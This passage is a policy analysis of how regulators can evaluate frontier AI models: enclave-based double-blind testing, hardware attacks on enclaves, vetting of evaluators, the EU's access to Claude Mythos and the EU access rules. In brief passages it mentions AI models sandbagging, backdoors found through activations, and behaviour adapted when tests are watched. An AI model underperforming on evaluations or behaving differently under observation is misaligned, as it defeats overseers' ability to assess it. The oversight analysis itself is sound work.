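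5. Each side uploads its real code and data, and may black out secret parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with proof that the hidden parts contain only approved operations.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

The blacked-out code in step 5 is a problem because neither side should approve a program it cannot read. But even a secret model design consists of elementary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, which open-source libraries provide. The developer can hide how it combines these operations, and a program called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list. For example, it would accept a hidden line that multiplies two tables but reject one that opens a network connection. None of the approved operations can send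 data out of the enclave, so the evaluator knows that the hidden code cannot do so. An evaluator can hide parts of its own test code in the same way.

The result still leaves the enclave, so the two sides should review it most carefully. A table of scores reveals little about the weights, but a program that returned the model's activations for thousands of chosen inputs could reveal much more, even if every operation in it was on the approved list.

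*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a related design in which the enclave signs a record that ties the test result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. If the developer later serves the model to customers from an enclave too, customers can check that it is the same model that was tested. They could then notice if the developer had given evaluators a more cautious version.

### The 2024 pilot

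*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a trial that OpenMined ran with staff from AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing, reviewing and approving the computation. Some participants found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

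The evaluators could see the model's whole architecture. This did not matter for GPT-2, but a developer would not accept it for an unreleased model. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could carry out the procedure together, but it did not test whether the procedure would protect anything valuable.

### The Gemini pilots

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method as removing the choice between handing over the test questions and handing over the model weights. Trask and colleagues give the details in a technical paper.

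The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is closed. The paper calls it "frontier-class", although it is one of Google's smaller models and dates from 2025. It ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud, attached to a computer with an Intel processor.

In one evaluation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff then judged. In the other evaluation, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore.

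According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. The evaluation is the closest precedent for a regulator because a Singapore government body tested a company's closed model without receiving a copy or revealing its questions.

The paper reports no safety scores, so it shows that such a test is feasible but not how safe the model is. It also doesn't measure how much the encryption slowed the model down. Its figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, and the account of the 2024 pilot also takes its similar figure from an outside source. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, which have an interest in the method's success, though the authors are open about its weaknesses.

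### Whom the evaluator still had to trust

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's protections. In the Gemini pilots, however, the cloud company was also the model's developer, and the evaluators were trying to hide their questions from it.

| Role | Who filled it | What the evaluator had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips | Intel and NVIDIA | The secret keys are safe and the closed firmware is sound |
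| Housing the server | Google | Nobody tampers with the machine |
| Signing and verifying the attestation | Google | The report is true |
| Writing the code that runs the model | Google | The parts that nobody outside could inspect do not copy the prompts |

The last row concerns the check in step 6. Google's code for running Gemini includes proprietary operations that are not in any open-source library, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. Some of the code was therefore neither inspected nor covered by the approved list. The project team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

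The builds were also not fully reproducible. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file.

None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. But a regulator investigating a developer would want more independence than AVERI had. It could rent the enclave from a cloud company that neither competes in AI nor belongs to the developer. It could also choose who verifies the attestation, since the designers of the 2024 pilot note that anyone could run a verification service. The uninspected code is harder to fix because only the developer can rewrite it.

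Model size is another limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that fills a terabyte would need at least 13 of them for the weights alone. The connections between the machines would also need encryption. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal how a model works, even if nobody could read the messages. Trask and colleagues list clusters of many machines as their next step. The method is still unproven for the largest models, which regulators most want to test.

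### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the enclaves of the main manufacturers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attached a device to a server's memory and extracted a key that signs attestations. They could then produce valid-looking reports for software that was running without protection, and they also passed NVIDIA's checks. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier estimates.

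In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a smaller device that anyone with access to the server can install within minutes. The device can also forge attestations on Intel's technology, the kind used in the Gemini pilots.

Intel, responding to *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated that its product's protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same position and that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

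These results weaken the argument that a cloud company would need the manufacturer's help to cheat. A dishonest employee with a cheap device and some time alone with the server might be enough. The evaluator's questions are at risk if the developer houses the server, and the weights are at risk if the government does. In the second case, a developer could reasonably consider the encrypted copy less safe than one that never left its own building.

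The best response is to guard the machine physically as well as encrypt it. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular chips they know are in secure places. For an important evaluation, the two sides could put those chips in a jointly supervised room, so that if either the guards or the encryption failed, the other would still provide protection.

Encrypted hardware does not stop every attack. XCA's *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious cloud operator could break AMD's version, which the 2024 pilot used, through software alone. An attestation also shows what software a server is running but not where the server is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker could exploit this to divert data from a genuine server to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation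 to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

Mistakes in the software around the enclave are a more ordinary danger. Trail of Bits audited a WhatsApp AI feature that uses enclaves before it launched and found several vulnerabilities, which Meta then fixed. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that any input left out of the measurements can become a weakness. A regulator should therefore pay for an independent audit of the whole system before running its first test.

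Even with these flaws, an enclave protects the questions better than an ordinary API. A dishonest developer could log questions sent through an API, but to read them in an enclave it would have to attack the hardware or hide something in the code.

### Which tests a regulator could run this way

Enclaves are currently most useful for putting a fixed list of secret questions to a model that fits on one machine. A regulator could test whether a model gives dangerous biological advice or produces illegal content, then reuse the same questions on the next model with less fear that they had leaked. It could also compare versions with and without safeguards, as long as the developer put the filters inside the enclave too. In the EU, this would fit well with the rule that authorities may request only strictly necessary data, because the Commission would receive answers and scores but no weights.

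The developer would have to accept not seeing the model's answers to the evaluator's questions. A model without safeguards might produce working attack code or instructions for a weapon. Approving the test code gives the developer some control over the number and form of the questions, but not their content. The method therefore suits a public body with strong security better than an unknown outside tester.

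An enclave in a commercial cloud is not secure enough for classified test questions. Because someone with physical access to the machine could attack the enclave, a government would probably want the machine in its own secure building. The developer would then have to decide whether to send its encrypted weights there.

Enclaves are also poorly suited to hacking tests for now, because the model has to run commands on other computers and the enclave's security depends on tightly limiting its connections. Neither pilot tried such a test. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt a model that tried to alter its own weights or test environment, because the hashes would no longer match. But in the system they describe, the machine hashes software as it loads, so it might not detect a later change.

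The method is least suited to exploratory work on a model's internals. Evaluators searching for a backdoor write new code after each result, and both sides have to approve each new program. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, 20 rounds of preparation and approval would take both sides about nine hours. The developer would also have to judge whether each set of exported activations revealed too much. An enclave could in principle run an analysis written entirely in advance, such as a program that trains probes for sandbagging and returns only their accuracy, though neither pilot tested this. For open-ended work, evaluators would do better with a flexible interface or a visit to the developer's premises.

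## Vetting officials and outside experts

Every way of running an evaluation gives somebody access to a developer's secrets. Security vetting screens for people who might betray those secrets to a foreign state or a criminal. Conflict-of-interest checks screen for people who would gain or lose from how a developer fares, and a candidate can easily pass one of these checks and fail the other.

### What a security clearance checks

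A security clearance is a government's decision, after checks, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. The holder also needs a work-related reason to see any particular document.

American applicants for a security clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and an official weighs the results against 13 guidelines, including ones on foreign influence and money problems. Access to some intelligence material, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), requires further approval.

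The European Commission asks the security authority of a person's home country to investigate them, then decides whether to authorise access to EU classified information. The lowest level of classified information requires no clearance.

| Level | Main checks | What it permits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK baseline standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, job history, criminal record | Ordinary government work | No published target |
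| UK Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | The above, plus security service records | Posts that terrorists might exploit | Target of 25 days |
| UK Security Check (SC) | The above, plus credit history | Regular access to SECRET material | Target of 25 days |
| UK Developed Vetting (DV) | The above, plus a long interview, referees and a full review of finances | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | Target of 95 days |
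| US Secret | Questionnaire, records and investigation | Secret material | 92 days on average |
| US Top Secret | A deeper investigation, often with interviews | Top Secret material | 205 days on average |
| EU Confidential and above | Set by the home country | EU classified material up to the approved level | Varies by country |

The British targets come from *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, a report by the NAO, the country's public spending auditor. They apply to 85% of cases, and the vetting agency has sometimes missed them badly. In April 2022 it completed only 7% of DV cases within 95 days. By April 2026 it was meeting its targets, according to a minister's written answer (Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*).

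The American averages, for late 2025, come from the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* and exclude the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports a newer average of 243 days for all Top Secret cases. Officials took more than half of that time to reach a decision after the investigation. These figures may be inaccurate, since GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had recorded their times incorrectly.

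An authority needs a group of people it has cleared before a model arrives, because an evaluation may have to be finished in less than a week, which leaves far too little time for vetting.

### A clearance does not settle who may see trade secrets

Clearances govern access to classified information, and a company's model weights are normally not classified. In the United States, information can be classified only if the government owns, produces or controls it, which rules out weights that a company trained for itself and keeps on its own servers. But a government's test questions, or its finding that a model can break into military networks, could be classified.

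A retired intelligence analyst might hold DV clearance and own shares in a developer. The clearance would not establish whether the analyst should test models made by that developer's main competitor. A Brazilian doctoral student with no clearance could lawfully examine the competitor's weights if the competitor agreed and the student signed a confidentiality agreement.

Articles 2 to 4 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set conditions on an expert's security protocols and independence, but do not mention security clearances. An expert who needed to see classified material during an evaluation would also need a clearance.

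### The EU test of independence

The AI Act requires outside evaluators to be independent of any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model. Those providers include small companies that sell AI products as well as the developer under examination. Evaluators must also be competent in AI and able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

Article 3 of the regulation lists what the Commission must consider when it judges independence:

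- ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the developer concerned, or any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

The Commission must "take into account" these ties, but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert under the regulation. It could appoint someone who advised a rival developer ten months ago if it had good reason to think the work no longer mattered. Twelve months is a minimum, so the Commission can look further back. The list fits organisations better than individuals and does not clearly mention a former employee's shares. Each expert must make a declaration of interest, which is the natural place to ask about such shares.

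Under Article 4, the Commission normally publishes a call with selection criteria. It can use the responses to build a standing list and later appoint people from it without another selection procedure. For urgent work, this list is probably more useful than a new call or a procurement procedure, provided that the Commission rechecks each person's ties before every evaluation, because someone may have started consulting for a developer since their last declaration.

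**The developer's right to object.** A developer may submit "reasoned observations" that an appointed expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The Commission may then end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point. (The clause cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, apparently a drafting slip.)

This standard is hard to meet. Evidence that an expert advised a competitor ten months ago would probably not meet it, since the Commission may have known about the contract and accepted it, but evidence that the expert is currently on the competitor's payroll probably would. Even then, the Commission "may" end the appointment but does not have to, and Article 3 does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission decides. A lower standard would let developers delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another, but the current one gives them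 little protection against a doubtful choice of expert.

The Commission can also end an appointment for poor security, or because a material change puts the expert's independence in "serious doubt". Both grounds are easier to establish, so a developer that learns of a new job offer or a careless security practice should report it as a reason to end the appointment, and not only as an objection to the original choice.

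### What AISI and CAISI ask of their staff

The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page states that the institute can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts require no national security vetting. A Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) or Security Check (SC) usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting (DV) at least ten, which would exclude most researchers who moved there for the job.

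The level depends on the post:

- For its Model Transparency team, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice of 2026 required a criminal record check and BPSS, with a strong preference for people eligible for CTC.
- The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* notice required SC and a willingness to undergo DV.
- The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* notice for a post on chemical and biological risks required DV and restricted the nationalities that could apply.

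AISI's Model Transparency team has access to the reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before it answers) of models from several developers. Competitors would value these traces highly, yet the post requires only the lowest level of checks. This is consistent with the purpose of clearances, but it means that developers depend on AISI's other controls to protect the traces.

CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, is stricter about nationality and says its employees must be US citizens. Its job notice for a cyber expert required a current Top Secret clearance with SCI access, because the work needed classified intelligence immediately. Its notice for the team that assesses frontier models listed no clearance requirement. Both posts required a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. Because the first disclosure can come after a recruit starts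 work, a manager should ask about shares and former employers before giving the recruit access to any model.

Outside experts can also join CAISI as guest researchers. The citizenship rule refers to employment, so it may not apply to them. Neither body's careers page sets out vetting rules for contractors, so a developer should ask about them before a test. Export controls can further restrict foreign nationals' access, as the next section explains with a US order of June 2026.

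### Moving to a developer afterwards

An evaluator who expects a job offer from a company may go easy on it, and one who accepts an offer brings the company knowledge of its competitors.

Britain has the most detailed rules. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* require senior civil servants to get approval for certain jobs for two years after leaving, and others normally for one year. They need approval if, for example, they have had official dealings with the new employer in the last two years or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Most AISI evaluators who wanted to join a developer would meet at least one of these conditions. The department can impose a waiting period of up to two years, ban the person from lobbying, or keep them out of part of the new employer's business.

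The conditions on officials who leave for AI companies can be light. DSIT, AISI's parent department, lists two officials whom it cleared to join Anthropic in 2025, and does not identify either as AISI staff. A deputy director for international AI policy started 18 days after leaving, but was barred from engaging with the government for three months and faced limits on lobbying for a year. The head of AI engineering started the day after leaving and had to promise not to use privileged information. These lists cover only senior officials, so they would not show where most of AISI's researchers go.

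The Business Appointment Rules are also weakly enforced. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, urged the government to explore sanctions for breaches (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*).

American law permanently bars former federal employees from representing a new employer to the government on a specific matter they personally worked on. It does not generally stop them from joining a developer whose model they tested, or from advising it behind the scenes. European Commission officials must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid a job that is related to their recent work and conflicts with the Commission's interests.

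Articles 3 and 4 of Regulation 2026/1755 set no such rule for the outside experts appointed under it. The European Commission is stricter with the lawyers and technical experts who see its unredacted file on behalf of an accused developer. If one of them joins that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must promptly tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The same requirement would make sense for the Commission's own evaluators, who may have seen much more.

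### How strict to be

Few people can search a model's activations for a backdoor, and many of those who can have worked for a developer. AISI's former chief scientist came from Google DeepMind (naml.us, *Reflections on AISI*), and its chief technology officer had led governance work at OpenAI (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). CAISI's notices cite a "severe shortage of candidates". Private testing companies also have ties to developers, because an agreement to test a model is a contract with its developer.

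Strict conditions can together rule out almost everyone, even if each sounds reasonable. In a hypothetical pool of 100 suitable specialists, 60 are excluded because they have had a contract with a developer in the past year. If half of the other 40 cannot get a clearance, and only a quarter of the remaining 20 are free on the right dates, the authority has five candidates.

The arguments for strict vetting are that even a few insiders can do great harm, as the leak of audit inspection plans to KPMG showed, and that public trust matters. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of the British research funding agency ARIA, took a senior job at Anthropic and planned to keep both posts. The government had approved safeguards, but Clifford resigned from ARIA five days after joining the company, according to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026). In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*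 (2026), the Business and Trade Committee asked ministers to publish their assessment of the conflict and say whether they would review the rules. Clifford was not an evaluator, but safeguards agreed in private could similarly discredit a test if they looked weak to the public.

Excluding people for their past also has drawbacks. CAISI lost a new director, Collin Burns, within days in April 2026. The reason was that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). If the Post is right, an ordinary check of work history before the appointment would have avoided the trouble. An evaluator who has never worked with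 a frontier model may also miss things that a former insider would notice.

On balance, authorities should be strict about current ties and more relaxed about old ones. A salary, a pending job offer or a large shareholding gives someone a reason to favour a company now, and most of these can be ended. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce that grew into AISI, the UK government had him agree to sell conflicting investments, including shares in Anthropic. If someone left a company three years ago, keeping them away from its models is usually enough. Clearances are worth the delay when the work involves classified material or access to a copy of the weights that a foreign state might try to steal.

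### One appointment, from call to departure

In the earlier example, the AI Office appoints outside experts for a six-week search for backdoors. The regulation requires only some of these steps, but the Commission could put the rest in the contract.

| Stage | Check | Record | Withhold or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Which skills and access the work needs, and whether any of it is classified | Selection criteria and unacceptable ties | Access that the test does not need |
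| Application | Jobs, contracts, grants, shares and job offers over at least 12 months | Signed declaration of interest | Applications with undisclosed ties |
| Selection | The expert's security protocols; clearance if necessary | Reasons for accepting any remaining tie | Candidates with a current stake in the result |
| Before the first login | Shares sold, contract signed, computer approved | Each system the expert may use, with an end date | All access until every item is complete |
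| During the test | New offers, contracts and investments; unusual downloads | Changes, objections and the Commission's replies | Access, while a serious doubt is open |
| Last day | Notes, files, devices and backups | A signed statement of what the expert returned or deleted | Accounts, security keys and building passes |
| Afterwards | New jobs, for a period set in the contract | Date and employer | The expert's place on the standing list, if a new tie rules them out |

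Suppose a candidate left a rival developer 14 months ago and still owns shares in it. The old job falls outside the 12-month minimum, but the shares are a current interest. The Commission should ask the candidate to sell them before the first login. If the company's restrictions on sales make that impossible, the Commission should choose someone else.

In the third week, the developer under examination offers the expert a job. The expert should report the offer the same day, even if they intend to refuse it, and the Commission should suspend the expert's account while it decides what to do. If the expert refuses in writing, they can probably continue. If they want to consider the offer, the Commission has grounds to end the appointment and should have a colleague repeat any important result that rests on the expert's judgement alone.

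Eight months after the test, the expert joins a third developer. The Commission cannot erase what the expert remembers, and nothing in Articles 3 and 4 lets it block the move. A notice clause in the contract would at least let the Commission learn of the job in time to remind the expert which information is still secret and to warn the developer whose model they examined.

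## Judging a developer's claim that access is too dangerous

Even when the evaluators have passed every check, a developer may refuse or delay access because it considers the model too dangerous to share. The regulator then has to judge whether the danger is real, and whether it justifies a refusal or only stricter conditions. The EU faced this problem in 2026, when getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about five months.

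### Claude Mythos and the EU

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 as a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than most human experts. It gave selected organisations a preview through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Commission asked for access for weeks without success, and had held four or five meetings with the company by 11 May. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic also declined to attend a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

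Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that around 1 June, Anthropic offered to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. The conditions were still open. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards.

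On 12 June, before the two sides had reached an agreement, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which is a notice that a particular company needs an export licence for something specific. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, even one of its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. (Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions.) Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. ENISA lost its offer of access, though some reports described it as "cut off". An ENISA official had confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have access.

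The department withdrew the order on 30 June. The next day, the Commission confirmed that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission's power to demand access to models took effect on 2 August. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

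Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA could use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing.

OpenAI was much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the American order had named only Anthropic's models. A closer comparison is from May, when OpenAI was offering the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, also a restricted model with strong hacking abilities, while Anthropic was still negotiating.

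### What caused the delay

Security was a plausible reason for caution. Outsiders had already used the Mythos preview without permission through a contractor, and hackers had broken into the Commission's cloud account in March. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that Anthropic might be trying to minimise leaks and bureaucracy. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said the UK's AISI had a proven track record.

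However, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that roughly 200 organisations had access to the preview by June. It is hard to believe that all of them protected their accounts better than the EU's cybersecurity agency would have. Law was also speaking as an outsider, and Anthropic declined to comment when the access finally came through.

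The evidence for American obstruction is stronger. Washington already opposed wider access in May, according to Schaefer. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic could not lawfully have given ENISA access without a licence. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that Britain asked for an exemption and the White House replied that there was "zero chance". Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which the next section covers, so it had reason to avoid another conflict with the government.

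American restrictions explain what happened in July and August less well. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 remained open only to approved American organisations after the order ended, but it is unclear how much this was Anthropic's decision and how much it was the government's.

Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to test. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that being a trusted partner of the US government can be worth money. Both motives are plausible, but no public evidence shows that either delayed ENISA's access. Commercial interest can also speed up access. OpenAI's offer in May made it look more cooperative than its main rival, so a regulator should not treat quick access as evidence that a model is safe.

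### What the export order means for evaluators

Under the June order, an evaluator's nationality mattered more than their clearance or employer. Any foreign expert working for the Commission would have needed a licence, and so would a foreign guest researcher at CAISI in the United States.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's question. Lawyers also disagreed about the government's motives. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern or a disproportionate reaction, but that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them.

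In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the concern involved a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. A regulator can reasonably hold a developer's security objections to the same standard.

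### The consultation on access rules

ENISA wanted to use Mythos, not to obtain its weights. The Commission's draft rules for evaluations, which were open for comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026, went much further.

BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to remove model weights from the list of what it could demand. It argued that developers are supposed to keep weights under strict control, and that a European demand for them would encourage governments with weaker security or hostile aims to demand them too. It also pointed out that the EU's code of practice lets evaluators work through an API, on the developer's premises or in secure hardware. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted API access as the preferred method and model access of any kind as a last resort.

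The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, took the opposite view in the same consultation. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argues that evaluators cannot find some dangers through an API alone. Uuk's main example is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging". Uuk concludes that nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning.

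The METR example shows that ordinary API access can be too shallow, but not that an evaluator needs a copy of the weights. A developer can reveal a model's reasoning, or let evaluators run probes on its activations, without moving the model. BSA also overreached when it asked the Commission to drop source code, because Article 92 of the AI Act explicitly mentions it.

BSA had a better argument about infrastructure. Many developers run their models on another company's cloud, and a model with published weights may be running on thousands of computers that its developer doesn't know about. The developer may have no right to give the Commission access to any of these machines. BSA therefore wanted to limit the power to infrastructure that the developer owns or controls, with a separate procedure for approaching other hosts.

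Both trade associations also objected to the phrase "all levels of access granted to employees". AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, pointed out that this standard would vary between companies, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

### What changed in the final rules

The table compares the draft with the regulation that the Commission adopted in July.

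| Issue | Draft | Final text | Closest to the wishes of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and hosting infrastructure | Included | Included | Future of Life Institute |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and expressly not the limit | Future of Life Institute |
| Link to the purpose of the test | Not stated in the access article | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | Industry, in part |
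| Changing the system's state | Included | Included, "during interaction with the model" | Future of Life Institute, with a clarification |
| Logging | Commission may have it "disabled and removed" | Commission may have it disabled | Future of Life Institute, with a small concession to industry |
| Objections to an expert | No formal route | Developer may submit reasoned observations | CCIA Europe |
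| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required | Future of Life Institute |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days | CCIA Europe, which wanted four weeks |
| Method of sharing live data | Commission decides | Commission decides, but may first invite proposals | CCIA Europe, in part |

The Commission kept nearly all the access it had proposed and made most of its concessions on procedure. The timing does not prove that the submissions caused the changes, since member states also had a say in the final text.

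Some requests from each side failed. BSA wanted the Commission to hold a structured dialogue with the developer before every demand for access, but the dialogue remains optional. Uuk wanted an explicit right to test models with and without safeguards. The final text does not mention this, although employee-level access should cover any version the developer's staff use.

CCIA Europe also asked for a strong cybersecurity provision, modelled on the EU's data protection law, to cover the Commission and its experts, but did not get one. This was probably the industry's most reasonable request. Granting it would also have helped the Commission, because a developer would find it much harder to call the Commission insecure if the Commission could show that it met a published standard.

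### The dispute over logging

CCIA Europe argued that switching off a developer's logs would conflict with the AI Act's requirement that developers of the riskiest models keep those models secure, and possibly with rules enforced by data protection or financial regulators. BSA added that without logs, a developer could not check that evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose. Uuk supported the power to switch off logs because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

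These arguments mostly concern different kinds of log. A record of prompts and answers reveals the test, while a record of logins, opened files and the amount of data leaving the server reveals much less and is more useful for detecting the theft of weights. The European Commission may order logging to be turned off only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation, so in most cases it should order this only for prompts and answers.

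Even the second kind can reveal what type of test is being run. Ten thousand short requests in an hour look like a standard set of questions, while one account that works for days on a simulated network looks like a hacking test. If that matters, the two sides could agree on a logging protocol, as BSA proposed. For example, the server could encrypt the full log with a key that only the Commission holds, and the Commission could agree to open the log if either side found signs of a breach. The developer would have to trust the Commission to keep that promise, so a neutral third party might be a better keyholder.

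The change from "disable and remove" to "disable" is small but useful, because a developer can turn its monitoring tools off for the evaluation without dismantling them, and turn them back on the day it ends.

### How far the security argument goes

The strongest security argument against giving a government a copy of the weights applies even if officials are careful. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and nobody can undo a theft. If criminals stole a model like Mythos, the victims would include hospitals and banks that had no part in the decision to share it. The developer has a legal duty to protect the model but cannot supervise security in a government building. Since evaluators can do most of their work on the developer's computers, even a small added risk may outweigh the benefit of a government copy.

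The main reply is that the company making this argument is the one under examination. It knows far more about the model than the regulator and has little to lose by objecting. The argument also becomes more persuasive as models become more dangerous, so a regulator that always accepted it would examine the most dangerous models least. Developers also accept comparable risks for commercial reasons, for example when they give contractors or large customers early access.

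Security is a convincing reason not to move weights to government computers when evaluators could run the same test elsewhere. It is a much weaker reason to refuse API access with named users, approved computers and accounts that the developer can close. Someone who stole one of those accounts could do real damage with a model like Mythos, but only until somebody noticed. Danger is therefore usually a poor reason to prevent a regulator from examining a model, though it does justify changing how the examination is done.

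### Whether Article 78 favours companies

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a July 2025 post on Oxford's law faculty blog, Gauci argues that the EU AI Act comes close to letting companies refuse access by calling something a trade secret. According to Gauci, Article 78 permits disclosure only where "strictly necessary", while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality. If EU law did let companies refuse on that basis, a regulator would have little use for a test of security objections.

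The wording of Article 78 does not support this claim. The strict necessity rule limits what authorities may request, but the article gives companies no right to refuse a valid request. It governs how authorities treat information once they have it, and requires them to protect the "effective implementation" of the Act (activemind.legal, *Article 78 – Confidentiality*). Gauci quotes the article as stating that protection "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but that phrase does not appear in it.

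Gauci also cites a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, as a correction to Article 78. The court held that a credit-scoring company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to withhold how it reached its decisions, and that an authority or court had to weigh the competing interests. The case concerned a person's rights under data protection law, so it applies to model evaluations only by analogy, but it fits Article 78 quite well because neither lets the company decide the matter alone.

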